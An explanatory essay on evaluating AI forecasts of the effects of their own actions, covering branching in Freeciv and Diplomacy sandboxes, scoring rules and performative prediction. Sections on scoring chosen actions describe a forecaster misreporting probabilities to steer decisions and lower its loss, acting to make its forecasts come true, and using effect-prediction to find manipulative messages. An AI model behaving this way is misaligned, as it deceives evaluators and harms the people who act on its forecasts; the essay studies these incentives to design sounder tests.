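# Testing AI forecasts of the effects of their own actions: simulated counterparties and sandboxes

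## What an intervention forecast is and what it takes to check one

An intervention forecast is the probability a forecaster gives to an outcome if the forecaster takes a specified action. Researchers usually study forecasts of things the forecaster doesn't influence, such as an election, a share price or the end of a war. The forecaster assigns a probability before the outcome is known, and researchers then score it against what happened. AI systems that negotiate, sell, give advice or play against opponents rely on intervention forecasts, stated or not, whenever they choose one move over another. These forecasts are hard to check because only the move the system made has an observable result.

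Suppose a language model is selling a used van by email. Before sending its next message, it forecasts that the buyer would accept a firm offer with probability 0.4 and a soft one with probability 0.6. It sends the soft offer, and the buyer accepts.

Three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether the buyer will accept. This is an ordinary forecast, and it has to account for which offer the model will make, so an onlooker who expects a firm offer one time in four should say 0.55. The second is whether the buyer will accept if the model makes the firm offer. This is the intervention forecast, which here is 0.4. The third is how much the firm offer changes the chance of acceptance compared with the soft one. This is the treatment effect, here a loss of 20 percentage points. The sale is a weak test of the 0.6 forecast for the soft offer, but it doesn't test the 0.4 and so can't confirm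 the 20-point difference. Getting one answer right also doesn't guarantee the others. If the true chances were 0.7 with the firm offer and 0.9 with the soft one, the model would have the effect exactly right but both probabilities too low by 0.3.

### Choosing an action and observing one

An intervention forecast is usually written as P(outcome | history, do(action)). This is the probability of the outcome, given everything that has happened so far, if the forecaster steps in and takes the action. Without the "do", the expression means how often the outcome followed in cases where somebody happened to take that action. The two probabilities differ when the people who acted knew something that isn't in the history.

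Suppose half of the van's potential buyers are eager and half are hesitant. Eager buyers accept a firm offer with probability 0.7 and a soft one with probability 0.9, while hesitant buyers accept them with probabilities 0.1 and 0.3. Firmness lowers the chance of acceptance by 20 percentage points for both groups, and a seller who can't tell them apart should forecast 0.4 for a firm offer and 0.6 for a soft one. But past sellers met their buyers in person and could tell. They made firm offers to 80 of 100 eager buyers and 20 of 100 hesitant ones, and soft offers to the rest. In their records, buyers accepted 58 of 100 firm offers and 42 of 100 soft ones. A model that learned from those records would wrongly conclude that firmness raises the chance of acceptance.

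Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* gives a political example of the same problem. A forecaster asked in 2025 whether the economy is more likely to be bad in 2027 if the Democrats win in 2026 may be right to say yes simply because a bad economy helps the opposition win and then persists. We can't infer from that answer whether voting for the Democrats hurts the economy. One possible solution is to ask the forecaster for many conditional forecasts, split by every variable that might matter, and compare cases that differ only in the action. This works in the van example, where the 20 points reappear when the records are split by type of buyer, but only if someone recorded the type. At least one company tries something like this, but Astral Codex Ten knows of no study of how well it works.

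### What public questions can resolve

AI systems are now very good at ordinary forecasting. The best-known test is ForecastBench, which continually asks AI systems questions about real future events. Software generates some of the questions from data series such as economic statistics, and the rest come from prediction platforms such as Metaculus and Polymarket. The systems are compared with the median forecast of superforecasters, people with exceptional track records. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute reported in *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* that it could no longer statistically distinguish the best systems from that median. The top entry, from the company Cassi AI, ranked above the superforecaster median on the questions from prediction platforms.

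This claim is a bit weaker than it sounds. The test of whether Cassi's system and the superforecasters were equally accurate gave a p-value of 0.41, so it found no significant difference, but that doesn't show they are equal. The Forecasting Research Institute also last polled superforecasters in 2024 and has extrapolated since. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* emphasizes this limitation. Good Judgment sells the work of human superforecasters and so has an interest in the matter, but the institute lists the same caveat itself. A live contest has since given the claim some support. In September, AI systems came first, second and fifth in the seasonal Metaculus Cup, the Hindustan Times reported in *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

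None of this checks the 0.4 for the firm offer. Resolving a forecast means establishing what happened so that someone can score it, and public questions can be resolved because everyone can observe what happened. If the condition in a conditional question isn't met, a prediction market has to return the stakes. More data of the same kind won't help. Ni, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *From Single-Actor Environments to Multi-Actor Event Worlds*, worked with 79 million merged orders from Polymarket and still could not verify what the price would have done after an order that the trader never placed.

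Skill at ordinary questions may not carry over to conditional ones. According to Astral Codex Ten, the Forecasting Research Institute tested this about a year earlier and found that the AI systems of the time did significantly worse on conditional questions. That report is second-hand, gives no figures, and covers models that newer ones have replaced.

### Branching

A simulated world removes the obstacle because the evaluator can run it more than once. Branching means restarting an environment from one saved state to see the result of each alternative action. For the van, the evaluator would save the conversation just before the offer, send the firm offer in one copy and the soft offer in another, and let both conversations continue.

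*ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) tests intervention forecasts in Freeciv, an open-source strategy game in which computer-run civilisations expand, trade and fight. A model reads a report on the game at turn 60 and answers questions about later turns. For the intervention questions, the researchers copied the saved game, switched one civilisation's government to a republic or added 500 gold to its treasury, and played the edited copy forward. In these pilots, the evaluators made the changes and told the model about them. The model never made a move itself, so the pilots did not test the incentive to misreport that arises when a forecaster also chooses the action.

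Two copies of a game reloaded from the same save may diverge even if nobody changes anything that matters, because reloading can change the order in which the program uses its random numbers. For *CivWorldBench*, which is also built on Freeciv, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) therefore ran four copies from each eligible saved state: an unedited control, a repeat of the control, the real edit, and a placebo edit that should make almost no difference. They compared the edited copy with the rerun control, never with the original game.

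The actions being compared may have little effect on the outcome. In *Long-Horizon Textual World Modeling through Structured Reasoning* (2026), models had to predict how a simulated business would develop under one of three courses of action, or branches. The first measure was how often a prediction landed nearer to its own branch than to a rival one. Every model scored between 57 and 65 percent, and so did a baseline that made the same prediction for all three branches. This happens because when two branches end up close together, a forecast near both looks good whether or not it used the action.

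The other problem is what happens after the first move. To compute the true outcome of an alternative action, the program in *World Agent* (2026) takes that action and then replays the later commands from the original run, without replanning. In the van example, the seller would open with the firm offer and then send the follow-up email written for the soft one. That outcome is well defined, but a seller deciding between the two offers wants to know what would happen if it opened firmly and then responded sensibly.

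### Three ways to score a forecast

*Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026) points out that forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 both amount to a yes but express very different confidence. The Brier score preserves this difference by squaring the gap between the probability and the result, where the result is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The model that gave the soft offer a probability of 0.6 and made the sale gets (0.6 − 1)² = 0.16. Lower is better, and always answering 0.5 gives a score of 0.25. The nine models Lee and colleagues compared most closely on ordinary Freeciv questions averaged between 0.220 and 0.313, so at least one did worse than if it had always answered 0.5.

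Mean absolute error is the average size of the miss, ignoring its direction. It suits quantities, particularly treatment effects. If a hundred runs of each branch showed that the firm offer causes a 35-point drop, the model's estimate of 20 would be off by 15 points. Averaging such misses over many negotiations gives the mean absolute error. It works poorly for scoring a probability against a single yes-or-no outcome. A forecaster who believes the probability is 0.6 has a lower expected absolute error when reporting 1 (0.40) than when reporting 0.6 (0.48), whereas reporting 0.6 gives the best expected Brier score.

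Calibration is measured over many forecasts. If a forecaster gives each of many events a 10 percent chance, about 10 percent of them should happen. Lee and colleagues cite an analysis of their Freeciv questions in which models estimated a treasury level that the true figure had a 10 percent chance of falling below. At the longest horizons, the true figure fell below that level about 50 percent of the time.

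How good models look depends heavily on what is scored. In Lee and colleagues' pilots, all nine models forecast the edited game more accurately when told about the edit, and this held for both edits. Li and colleagues scored the effect itself, comparing the difference between a model's forecasts with and without the edit to the actual difference between the two branches. Their measure, Capture, is 1 minus the ratio of the model's total absolute error to the total absolute error from always predicting no effect. A score of zero therefore means the model did no better than always predicting no effect. Nine of eleven models scored below −0.3 in the main setting, and the best, Claude Opus 5, scored −0.08.

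The two results are compatible. If a model's forecast for a treasury is too low, raising it at any mention of gold will improve it, even if the model is quite wrong about the gold's effect. The models in *CivWorldBench* do seem to adjust in something like this indiscriminate way, since they moved their forecasts about as much for placebo edits as for real ones. They mostly got the direction of the effect right more often than chance, but got the size wrong. Even GLM-5.3, the best at forecasting quantities in the unedited game, had a Capture of −0.25.

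I would be careful about calling this a general inability, though.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored −0.60 on its own and +0.13 when Li and colleagues gave it tools and a manual of the game's rules and regularities. Much of the model's initial shortfall came from missing information about how this particular game works.

### Who responds to the action

Ni and colleagues split the forecast into two parts, summed over everything the other actors might do:

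P(outcome | history, own action) = Σ P(others' actions | history, own action) × P(outcome | history, everyone's actions)

The first factor describes how the others behave, and the second describes how the world responds once everyone has acted. A counterparty is anyone who responds to the action. Evaluators can choose among different counterparties, and the choice affects how much of this sum they know.

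A rules engine, the program that works out the result of everyone's moves in a game, completely determines the second factor. Ni and colleagues replayed 33,279 recorded human games of Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players write their orders in secret. The engine reproduced 99.7 percent of the games exactly, so it can be trusted to work out the results of orders that nobody gave. But it doesn't predict what players will order, and in the Diplomacy experiments models do far worse once they have to guess the other players' orders.

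A scripted counterparty follows a written rule that the evaluator knows, such as "accept any price under £4,000, otherwise haggle once, then walk away." The evaluator can therefore compute the right answer to every intervention forecast and repeat the test easily. Real buyers don't follow such a rule, however, and even a script may not behave as expected. Li and colleagues found that several personality traits of Freeciv's built-in opponents had little or no effect on play, and had to patch the game to make them work.

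The next option is a trained policy, a program that has learned its behaviour from data. Ni and colleagues used DipNet, which learned to imitate human Diplomacy players, as the opponents when they let models act. It always gives the same orders in the same situation, so branches are easy to compare, but its decision rule isn't written in a form people can read. DipNet also never adapts, and the researchers warn that their findings may not extend to humans or to opponents that learn.

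A simulated counterparty, such as a language model playing the buyer, can read the actual email and write its own reply, including an offended one. The evaluator can restart the conversation from the same line as often as the budget allows. Because the replies vary, estimating an acceptance rate takes many runs, and the evaluator still has to measure how closely that rate matches the rate among people.

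Using a real buyer removes the question of realism, but the tester can no longer check how the same buyer would have responded without the firm offer, because the buyer can't unread it. The tester can only assign offers at random across many buyers, as experiments on people do, which gives the average effect for the group rather than the effect on this buyer.

### Why test this ability separately

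Forecasting is useful to nearly everyone. The Straits Times, in *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, mentions government policy, company decisions, scientific research and insurance. Predicting the effects of one's own actions is useful first of all to whoever is acting. A system that knows which of two messages will persuade someone can send that one, and the calculation is the same whether the message is a fair offer or a half-truth. A system that wanted to manipulate people could use this ability to search for a message that works, instead of having to rely on luck or on habits picked up in training.

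Every useful planner needs to be able to forecast the effects of its own actions. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) observes that any decision contains an implicit forecast. A doctor choosing between two drugs is comparing two intervention forecasts, and a negotiator who can't foresee that an offer will insult the buyer will negotiate badly.

*CivWorldBench* provides some evidence for this reply. Li and colleagues had four models advise another model on its plans. Advice from Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol raised the game score by more than a point over what the playing model achieved by reviewing its own plan. Advice from Kimi K3, the best ordinary forecaster of the four, lowered it. They take this as a sign that good advice depends on reading opponents and predicting effects. This interpretation is tentative because there were only four advisers and Sol scored lower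 overall than Kimi on the intervention tasks.

So a high score is not by itself a sign of bad intent. *The Scientist AI*, by Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, treats agency as a combination of intelligence, goals, and the range of actions open to a system. Predicting effects is part of intelligence, and they argue that removing either the goals or the range of actions greatly reduces the risk. They propose combining a generator, which produces hypotheses and arguments, with an estimator, which only gives probabilities and should have no preference about outcomes. They concede that even a neutral estimator must understand the consequences of its own estimates to estimate well, because people may act on a forecast and so change the outcome.

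## Scoring forecasts when the forecaster chooses what happens

In the Freeciv pilots, the evaluators decided what to change and the model only had to forecast the result. A model that picks its own move, or gives advice that someone follows, also influences which of its forecasts anyone can check, so it can improve its score without forecasting any better.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, meaning that a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. This guarantee depends on the assumption that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event. McCarthy, an early writer on such rules, made this assumption in 1956, as *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out, and most later work makes it too.

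### How a lie can improve the score

Suppose a decision maker must choose between two actions, X and Y, and asks a forecaster how likely each is to succeed. She takes the action with the higher reported probability and scores only the forecast for that action. The forecaster knows that X would succeed with probability 0.05 and Y with probability 0.6.

If the forecaster reports honestly, the decision maker takes Y, and the expected Brier loss is 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. If it reports 0.01 for Y instead, she takes X and scores the honest forecast of 0.05, so the expected loss is 0.05 × 0.95² + 0.95 × 0.05² = 0.0475. The false report reduces the forecaster's expected loss by about four fifths, but it also reduces her chance of success from 60 percent to 5 percent. Because she never tries Y, she never finds out that the 0.01 was false.

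The Brier score still rewards an honest forecast for the action the decision-maker takes, since no report on X does better in expectation than a report of 0.05. But even an honest forecaster has a lower expected loss on near-certain events than on uncertain ones, so it gains by steering her towards the action whose outcome is easiest to predict.

Decision markets have a similar flaw. Robin Hanson proposed them in 1999 as a way to choose between actions. The decision-maker opens a betting market on the result of each action, takes the action with the best odds, and cancels all bets on the others. Othman and Sandholm pointed out the incentive problem in 2010, and Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014), in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making*, illustrate it with a company choosing between solar and wind power. The market's forecast is a 2/3 chance of profit for solar and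 2/5 for wind. The last trader agrees about wind but thinks the chance for solar is only 1/3. The market pays traders for improving its forecast. If she reports both beliefs honestly, the company picks wind, and she earns nothing because she didn't change the wind forecast. If she reports 1/3 for solar but falsely claims that wind has no chance, the company picks solar, and she expects to earn 2/9 of a point for correcting the solar forecast.

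These arguments assume a forecaster that maximises its expected score, which a language model answering a question may not do. But developers train models on scores and use scores to choose between them. Suppose two models both forecast honestly, but one tends to choose Y and the other X. A leaderboard that scores each model on its chosen action will show a loss of 0.24 for the model that chooses Y and 0.0475 for the model that chooses X, so it will rank the model that chooses X higher even though its choices are much worse.

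### Giving every action a chance

Chen and colleagues fix the incentive by having the decision maker choose partly at random. She gives every action a positive probability q, takes one action, and divides the score for that action's forecast by its q, a method called inverse-probability weighting. If she takes an action one time in twenty, she multiplies the score for its forecast by twenty when she does, so on average each forecast counts as much as if she tested it every time.

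Suppose she takes the action with the higher reported chance 95 percent of the time and the other one 5 percent. Honest reports then have an expected loss of 0.95 × (0.24 / 0.95) + 0.05 × (0.0475 / 0.05) = 0.2875, which is the sum of the two ordinary losses because the chances of taking each action cancel. If the forecaster reports Y at 0.01, she rarely takes Y, but when she does, the loss is divided by the small chance of taking it. The false forecast therefore contributes its full expected loss of 0.6 × 0.99² + 0.4 × 0.01² = 0.5881, and the total rises to 0.6356.

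Randomising without the weights would not be enough, as the expected losses in this example show:

| What the evaluator scores | Honest reports | Y reported at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| Only the action with the higher reported chance | 0.2400 | 0.0475 |
| One action, chosen 95/5 at random, unweighted | 0.2304 | 0.0745 |
| One action, chosen 95/5 at random, weighted by 1/q | 0.2875 | 0.6356 |
| Both actions | 0.2875 | 0.6356 |

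Chen and colleagues also prove that a decision market can make honesty the uniquely best policy for every forecaster only if every action has a positive chance of being chosen. If two forecasters disagree only about an action that the decision maker will never take, any given report has the same expected score for both, so no scoring rule can make honesty uniquely best for each. Chen and colleagues compare the decision maker to a teaching assistant who has time to mark only one question per exam. Students will neglect the questions he is unlikely to mark, unless he might mark any of them and gives the unlikely ones more weight.

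The repair makes scores very noisy. At q = 0.05, a result from X is weighted by 20. In the example, the decision maker takes X and sees it succeed about once in 400 decisions, and the weighted loss is then 0.9025 × 20 = 18.05, more than sixty times the average. She would need about 17 times as many decisions to estimate the forecaster's average loss as precisely as she could by testing both actions every time. She can make q as small as she likes without spoiling the incentive, but a smaller q makes the scores noisier.

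She must also take X one time in twenty, even after learning that it fails 95 percent of the time, and Chen and colleagues concede that forecasters may not believe she will. This matters less in a simulation. Wang and Pfeiffer (2022), in *Decision Market Based Learning For Multi-agent Contextual Bandit Problems*, used scoring rules of this type to train simulated agents with different information to make good joint choices between options.

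### Always taking the best action

Some decision makers can't or won't randomise. In *Decision Scoring Rules*, Oesterheld and Conitzer find that a decision maker who always follows an expert's recommendation can give the expert a strict incentive to honestly reveal the best action and that action's expected utility (its average value to the decision maker), but nothing else about the possible outcomes.

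The reason is again that more predictable outcomes get higher scores. Suppose the best action leads to one of ten outcomes with equal probability, while another leads to a bad outcome for certain. In the version of the Brier score that Oesterheld and Conitzer use, where higher is better, an honest forecast scores 1 for the bad action and an expected 1/10 for the good one. An expert rewarded according to this score will therefore recommend the bad action and correctly forecast its outcome.

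Their solution is to give or sell the expert shares in the decision maker's project. When there are only two outcomes, one such rule amounts to subtracting 1 from the Brier loss whenever the action succeeds. In the X and Y example, honest reports then have an expected loss of 0.24 − 0.6 = −0.36, while lying to steer her to X gives 0.0475 − 0.05 = −0.0025. The expert now has a lower expected loss from reporting honestly.

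This is a sensible way to pay an adviser but a poor way to test intervention forecasts. The report on X isn't scored, so the evaluator can't check the treatment effect. The score also rewards having good options, so a model selling a better van could score higher without forecasting any better.

*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) offers another way to take the best action every time, by scoring two or more forecasters against each other so that one's gain is another's loss. The decision maker uses the most favourable forecast she receives for each action. Suppose two forecasters both know the true chances, and one reports 0.01 for Y while the other truthfully reports 0.6. She still takes Y, and the first forecaster's expected loss is 0.348 higher than the second's. Forecasts for the actions she doesn't take still aren't scored, so the forecasters have no incentive to lie about them or to make them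 accurate.

### Scoring every action

Branching makes the lottery unnecessary. The evaluator runs one branch with X and one with Y, and scores both forecasts. Both actions are now certain to be run (q = 1), so no result needs extra weight. The forecaster can't prevent the test of Y by reporting 0.01 for it, and the expected penalty for that lie is the same as under the weighted lottery, with much less noise. The bad action also harms nobody outside the sandbox.

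The evaluator has to score every branch. If she runs them all but counts only the one the model would have chosen, the original incentive comes back. In tests with real people, random choice with weights is the nearest substitute.

Branching also can't make a forecaster honest if the forecaster has goals besides its score. *Eliciting Forecasts from Self-interested Experts* (2011) studies experts who prefer some of the decision maker's actions to others, and compensates them for what they lose when she takes an action they like less. But as Chen and colleagues note, the event being forecast in that model doesn't depend on the action, so the result doesn't directly apply to intervention forecasts. A model with a preference for one offer may accept a worse score to get that offer sent if its forecasts also determine which offer a real buyer receives.

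### Making a forecast come true

Misreporting means stating a probability that the forecaster doesn't believe. A forecaster can also state what it believes and then act to make that forecast come true.

In the branch where the van seller makes the firm offer, the honest forecast of acceptance is 0.4, with an expected loss of 0.24. But if the model also writes the rest of the emails, it can sincerely forecast 0 and then insult the buyer so that the sale falls through. Its loss is then 0, and the forecast looks excellent in the records. Branching removes the incentive to misreport but doesn't prevent this failure, because the evaluator controls only the opening move in each branch and the model controls what follows.

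Sometimes publishing the forecast is enough to change the outcome. Researchers call such a forecast performative. *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) treats putting a predictive model into use as an intervention in the causal sense, so the forecast itself belongs inside the do( ). Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper whose AI forecasts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers see the forecast and decide whether to withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the probability of a run becomes

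f(p) = p − 1.5 (p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Three forecasts, 10, 60 and 90 percent, are fixed points, meaning that publishing them makes them exactly right. Oesterheld and colleagues use fixed points as their standard of honesty because the published number matches what the forecaster believes after publishing it.

Under the Brier score, however, publishing 10 percent has an expected loss of 0.09. Publishing 100 percent raises the chance of a run to 94.6 percent and has an expected loss of 0.054, the lowest available. A forecaster that minimised its expected loss would therefore announce that a run was certain, even though this would be slightly inaccurate and would very probably ruin the bank.

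Oesterheld and colleagues show that any scoring rule that makes honesty uniquely best when forecasts don't affect events will give another forecast a better score than the only honest one in some situations where they do. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts influence events, the best-scoring forecast is almost never honest, leaving aside forecasts that give some outcome a probability of zero. In their simulations of forecasts over five outcomes with randomly generated influence, the average distance between the best-scoring forecast and the probabilities it brought about was 0.10. These are toy models, so the figure is weak evidence of how large the error would be in practice.

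A better scoring rule helps only in part. For yes-or-no questions, Oesterheld and colleagues can choose a rule that makes the error as small as they like if they know a limit on how strongly the forecast influences the outcome. But that rule can penalize a mistake near 2/3 exponentially more than the same mistake near 1/2, so a model trained with it might become careless about probabilities near 1/2. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small. In *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, Chan (2022) finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate, in a model of yes-or-no forecasts that also includes audits.

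*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) shows that a predictor can be calibrated on outcomes it helps to shape and still have the highest possible expected loss, so checking calibration doesn't solve the problem. In the milder case of the bank, a newspaper that always publishes a 60 percent chance of a run will be perfectly calibrated, with an expected loss of 0.24. If it had published 10 percent instead, it would have been just as well calibrated, with an expected loss of 0.09 and far fewer bank runs.

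A more promising approach is to stop rewarding the forecaster for its influence. In *Performative Prediction*, Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call a forecast performatively stable if it is the best response to the outcomes that follow from acting on it, with those outcomes held fixed. They also give conditions under which repeated retraining leads to such a forecast. In the bank example, retraining means publishing a forecast, seeing how often runs follow, publishing that frequency as the next forecast, and repeating this. The forecasts settle at 10 percent if the first one is below 60 percent, and at 90 percent if it is above. Oesterheld and colleagues favour methods like this because the forecaster ends up honest and never selects an outcome to improve its score. Depending on the first forecast, though, readers may still face a 90 percent chance of a bank run.

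Sandboxes allow some simpler precautions. The evaluator can hide the forecast from the counterparty, so that reading it can't change how the counterparty behaves. She can ask only about the counterparty's next reply, which arrives before the model can act again. For longer plans, she can have a second copy of the model continue the interaction without seeing the forecast or being scored on it.

### Misjudging one's own later moves

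A forecast about a multi-step plan is partly a forecast of what the planner will do later. In *Limitations of Agents Simulated by Predictive Models*, Douglas, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) argue that a model trained to predict other people's behaviour can get this part wrong even if it predicts its training data perfectly.

They illustrate this with a three-round game in which the player chooses a diamond or a heart each round. Three diamonds always win. Starting with a heart wins half the time, whatever comes next, and every other sequence loses. A model is trained on players who choose at random, then plays by predicting which card a winner would choose. Among the random players, starting with a diamond wins only one time in four, because most of them choose a heart later. Two thirds of the winners started with a heart, so the model favors a heart. But if it started with a diamond, it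 would choose diamonds in the next two rounds and win every time. The correct intervention forecast for starting with a diamond is therefore 1, but the model's forecast is 0.25, the win rate among the random players.

Douglas and colleagues use the term "predictor-policy incoherence" for a model that treats its first move as evidence of what kind of player is moving, and so expects its later moves to be as poor as those of the players it learned from. This would make models avoid plans that need several good moves in a row, so it can't by itself explain the overrated plans that turn up in Diplomacy.

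Another error, which Douglas and colleagues take from earlier work by Ortega and colleagues, does produce overconfidence. Suppose a model learns from the trades of an expert who can tell when a share is about to rise, so every purchase in the records is followed by a profit. When the model itself buys a share at random, it wrongly treats the purchase as evidence that the share will rise, and forecasts a profit.

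One test used a simulated padlock with 15 switches. Ten positions of the code never changed, while the other five changed from game to game and were known only to the experts whose play the model learned from. The model therefore expected the lock to open after it set the last five switches, even though it was guessing. Further training on its own attempts, with failures marked as failures, cut the gap between its forecasts of its own results and the truth from 1.39 to 0.18 (measured by KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions match). Its rate of opening the lock rose only from 16.3 to 17.1 percent.

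The evidence for predictor-policy incoherence is weaker. Douglas and colleagues trained a small model on all 255,168 possible games of tic-tac-toe, had it imitate winners against a random opponent, and then retrained it twice on its own games. Its average score when moving first rose from 0.71 to 0.83, where a win counts 1 and a draw 0.5. But their measure of incoherence fell after the first retraining and then rose above its starting value. This doesn't contradict their proof that incoherence disappears in the limit of endless retraining, but it means the experiment shows better play rather than better self-prediction.

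All of this is theory with toy demonstrations, and Douglas and colleagues leave full-scale language models to future work. They also note that developers already apply a version of the fix, since turning a language model into an assistant usually involves training it on its own outputs. How much of either error remains after that training is an empirical question.

Branching can help answer this question if the model replans after each alternative opening. A design without replanning, like the one in *World Agent*, would miss the error because its results don't include the model's later choices. If an identical copy continued from each branch without being told the forecast, the results would include those choices, and the copy would have no reason to make the forecast come true.

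## Games whose rules give an exact answer: Diplomacy

Diplomacy is a board game set in Europe just before the First World War. Seven players each command the armies and fleets of one great power and fight over 34 supply centres, the provinces that determine how many units a player may keep. A player who holds 18 of them wins. The game has no dice or cards, so the rules determine what happens once everyone has given orders, and a forecast is uncertain only because of what the other players might do.

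Players start a turn by negotiating in private, and nothing they promise is binding. They then write their orders in secret, and all orders take effect at the same time. In a movement phase, each unit can hold its position, move or support another unit. A fleet can instead carry an army across the sea. Beaten units withdraw in a retreat phase, and players add or remove units in an adjustment phase.

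Every unit has the same strength, so winning a battle takes support. Suppose Italy's army in Venice attacks Trieste, where an Austrian army is holding. Without support, the attack is one against one and fails. If a German army in Tyrolia supports the attack, it is two against one and Italy takes Trieste. If a second Austrian army, in Vienna, then supports the one in Trieste, it is two against two and the attack fails. If the army in Vienna attacks Tyrolia instead, it cuts the German support, so the attack is one against one again and fails.

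A rules engine applies these rules to any board and any set of orders, including orders nobody gave. An evaluator can load a position from an old game, change Italy's order, and compute exactly what would have happened if the other players' orders had stayed the same. Ni and colleagues could trust its results for such orders because it had reproduced almost all the recorded games they replayed.

### Certain rules, uncertain forecasts

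Italy has to choose before it sees anyone else's orders. Suppose the army in Trieste is sure to hold and nobody will attack Tyrolia. Italy believes there is a 0.7 probability that Germany will support the attack and a 0.8 probability that Austria will leave Trieste without a second defender. It also believes these choices are independent.

| Germany | Austria | Probability | Result from the engine |
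|---|---|---|---|
| Supports | No second defender | 0.7 × 0.8 = 0.56 | Italy takes Trieste |
| Supports | Second defender | 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 | Attack fails |
| Doesn't support | No second defender | 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 | Attack fails |
| Doesn't support | Second defender | 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 | Attack fails |

The table follows Ni and colleagues in separating the other players' behaviour from the world's response. In Diplomacy the game engine determines the response, so the probability of the outcome given everyone's orders is always 1 or 0. Only the first row contributes to the sum, so the intervention forecast is 0.56, and its uncertainty comes entirely from the other players' orders.

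A forecaster who knows the rules perfectly can still get the probability wrong by considering only the most likely future. In that future, Germany supports, Austria doesn't reinforce, and the attack succeeds, so the forecaster gives a probability of 1. Its expected Brier loss is 0.44, compared with 0.25 for forecasting the correct probability of 0.56.

The assumption that Germany and Austria act independently also matters. If Austria reinforces Trieste only when Germany withholds its support, the attack succeeds with probability 0.7. If Austria reinforces only when Germany does support, perhaps because Germany has leaked the plan, the probability is 0.5. In both cases, a forecaster who assumed independence would get the attack's probability wrong even with the correct probabilities for each player.

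Strong Diplomacy programs have needed estimates of this kind for years. *Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (Bakhtin, Brown and colleagues, 2022) describes Cicero, a Meta AI system that played the full game, including negotiation, against people. Cicero used the board and the conversation so far to predict every other player's orders, chose its own orders in response, and used a language model to write messages that fit its plan. It recomputed the plan whenever it sent or received a message. Across 40 anonymous games in an online league, Cicero scored more than double the human average and ranked in the top 10 percent of participants who played more than one game.

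League results measure playing skill, though, and a good tactician can win with mediocre forecasts. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (Duffy, Paech and colleagues, 2025) cites a later analysis that credits Cicero's success mainly to its strategy rather than its communication.

### Forecasting the next board

Ni and colleagues tested the forecasts directly by having language models write out the next board for positions from recorded seven-player games without negotiation. In one condition, the model received every player's orders and only had to work out the result. In the other, it received the orders of one player, the agent, and also had to anticipate those of the other six, much as a player must during a game.

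They prompted two OpenAI models, GPT-6-Sol and GPT-6-Luna, and fine-tuned two small open models from Alibaba, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, on 20,000 examples. A forecast counted as an exact match only if every unit and every supply centre on the board was right. These are the percentages of exact matches on 1,000 test positions:

| Forecaster | All phases, everyone's orders | All phases, own orders only | Movement phases, everyone's orders | Movement phases, own orders only |
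|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, fine-tuned | 65.1 | 20.8 | 30.8 | 1.8 |
| Qwen3-1.7B, fine-tuned | 59.7 | 20.1 | 23.6 | 1.6 |
| GPT-6-Sol | 40.5 | 7.5 | 10.1 | 1.4 |
| GPT-6-Luna | 29.1 | 6.7 | 3.4 | 1.0 |
| Assume every order shown succeeds | 51.1 | 7.7 | 4.8 | 1.9 |

The figures for all phases make the models look better than they should because they include retreats and adjustments, which are easy to predict. Orders in those phases rarely conflict, and Qwen3-8B got every such board right when given every player's orders. In movement phases, where units fight, no model given only the agent's orders beat the crude assumption that those orders succeed and all other players' units stay where they are.

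More data taught the models the rules but hardly helped them anticipate the other players. After training on 320,000 examples, Qwen3-8B matched 87.7 percent of movement boards when given every player's orders, but 1.9 percent when given only the agent's orders.

Exact match is a strict measure, however. A model that predicted each of twenty orders from other players correctly 90 percent of the time, independently, would get all twenty right only 12 percent of the time. People in the same position also choose differently, so even an ideal forecaster would miss many boards, and the highest achievable score is unknown. DipNet, the program that learned to imitate human players, predicted 45.9 percent of the other players' individual orders, the best result of any method tested, but when the engine resolved those predicted orders, only 0.1 percent of the movement boards matched.

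Accuracy on individual orders is therefore more informative, and the language models fall short on it. Qwen3-8B correctly predicted 30.7 percent of the other players' orders and GPT-6-Sol 20.7 percent. Always guessing a unit's most common order in the training games would have scored 22.6 percent. Qwen3-1.7B's accuracy rose from 29.6 to 36.1 percent when it could also see the previous three phases.

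GPT-6-Sol had some trouble applying the rules. When Ni and colleagues had it predict the other players' orders before predicting the board, its exact matches rose from 7.5 to 11.9 percent. They rose to 17.1 percent when the game engine, instead of the model, resolved the predicted orders. The model ran at low reasoning effort and received neither a map nor a list of legal orders. Better support would probably raise its scores, as tools and a manual did for GPT-5.6 Sol in Freeciv.

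Errors also build up when a model forecasts from its own forecasts. Ni and colleagues ran 500 sequences of five phases, using each predicted board as the starting point for the next prediction. Hardly any predicted boards were entirely correct, so they used the F1 score, which compares boards unit by unit and penalises both missing and invented units. Given everyone's orders, Qwen3-8B scored 94.1 out of 100 at the fifth step, close to the 97.9 it scored when it saw the true board before each step. Given only the agent's orders, it scored 55.4, compared with 86.5 when it saw the true boards, and GPT-6-Sol scored 53.9, compared with 86.6.

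### Orders that nobody gave

All of these forecasts concern orders that players gave. To test forecasts about orders they didn't give, Ni and colleagues took 504 movement positions and replaced one player's orders with random legal orders, orders sampled by how often people give them, the original orders with one unit's order changed, or hold orders for every unit. Each model forecast the board under the original orders and under the altered ones. The researchers compared the difference between the two forecasts with the difference between the engine's two results. Because everyone else's orders were held fixed, the difference between the engine's results is the exact treatment effect of the change.

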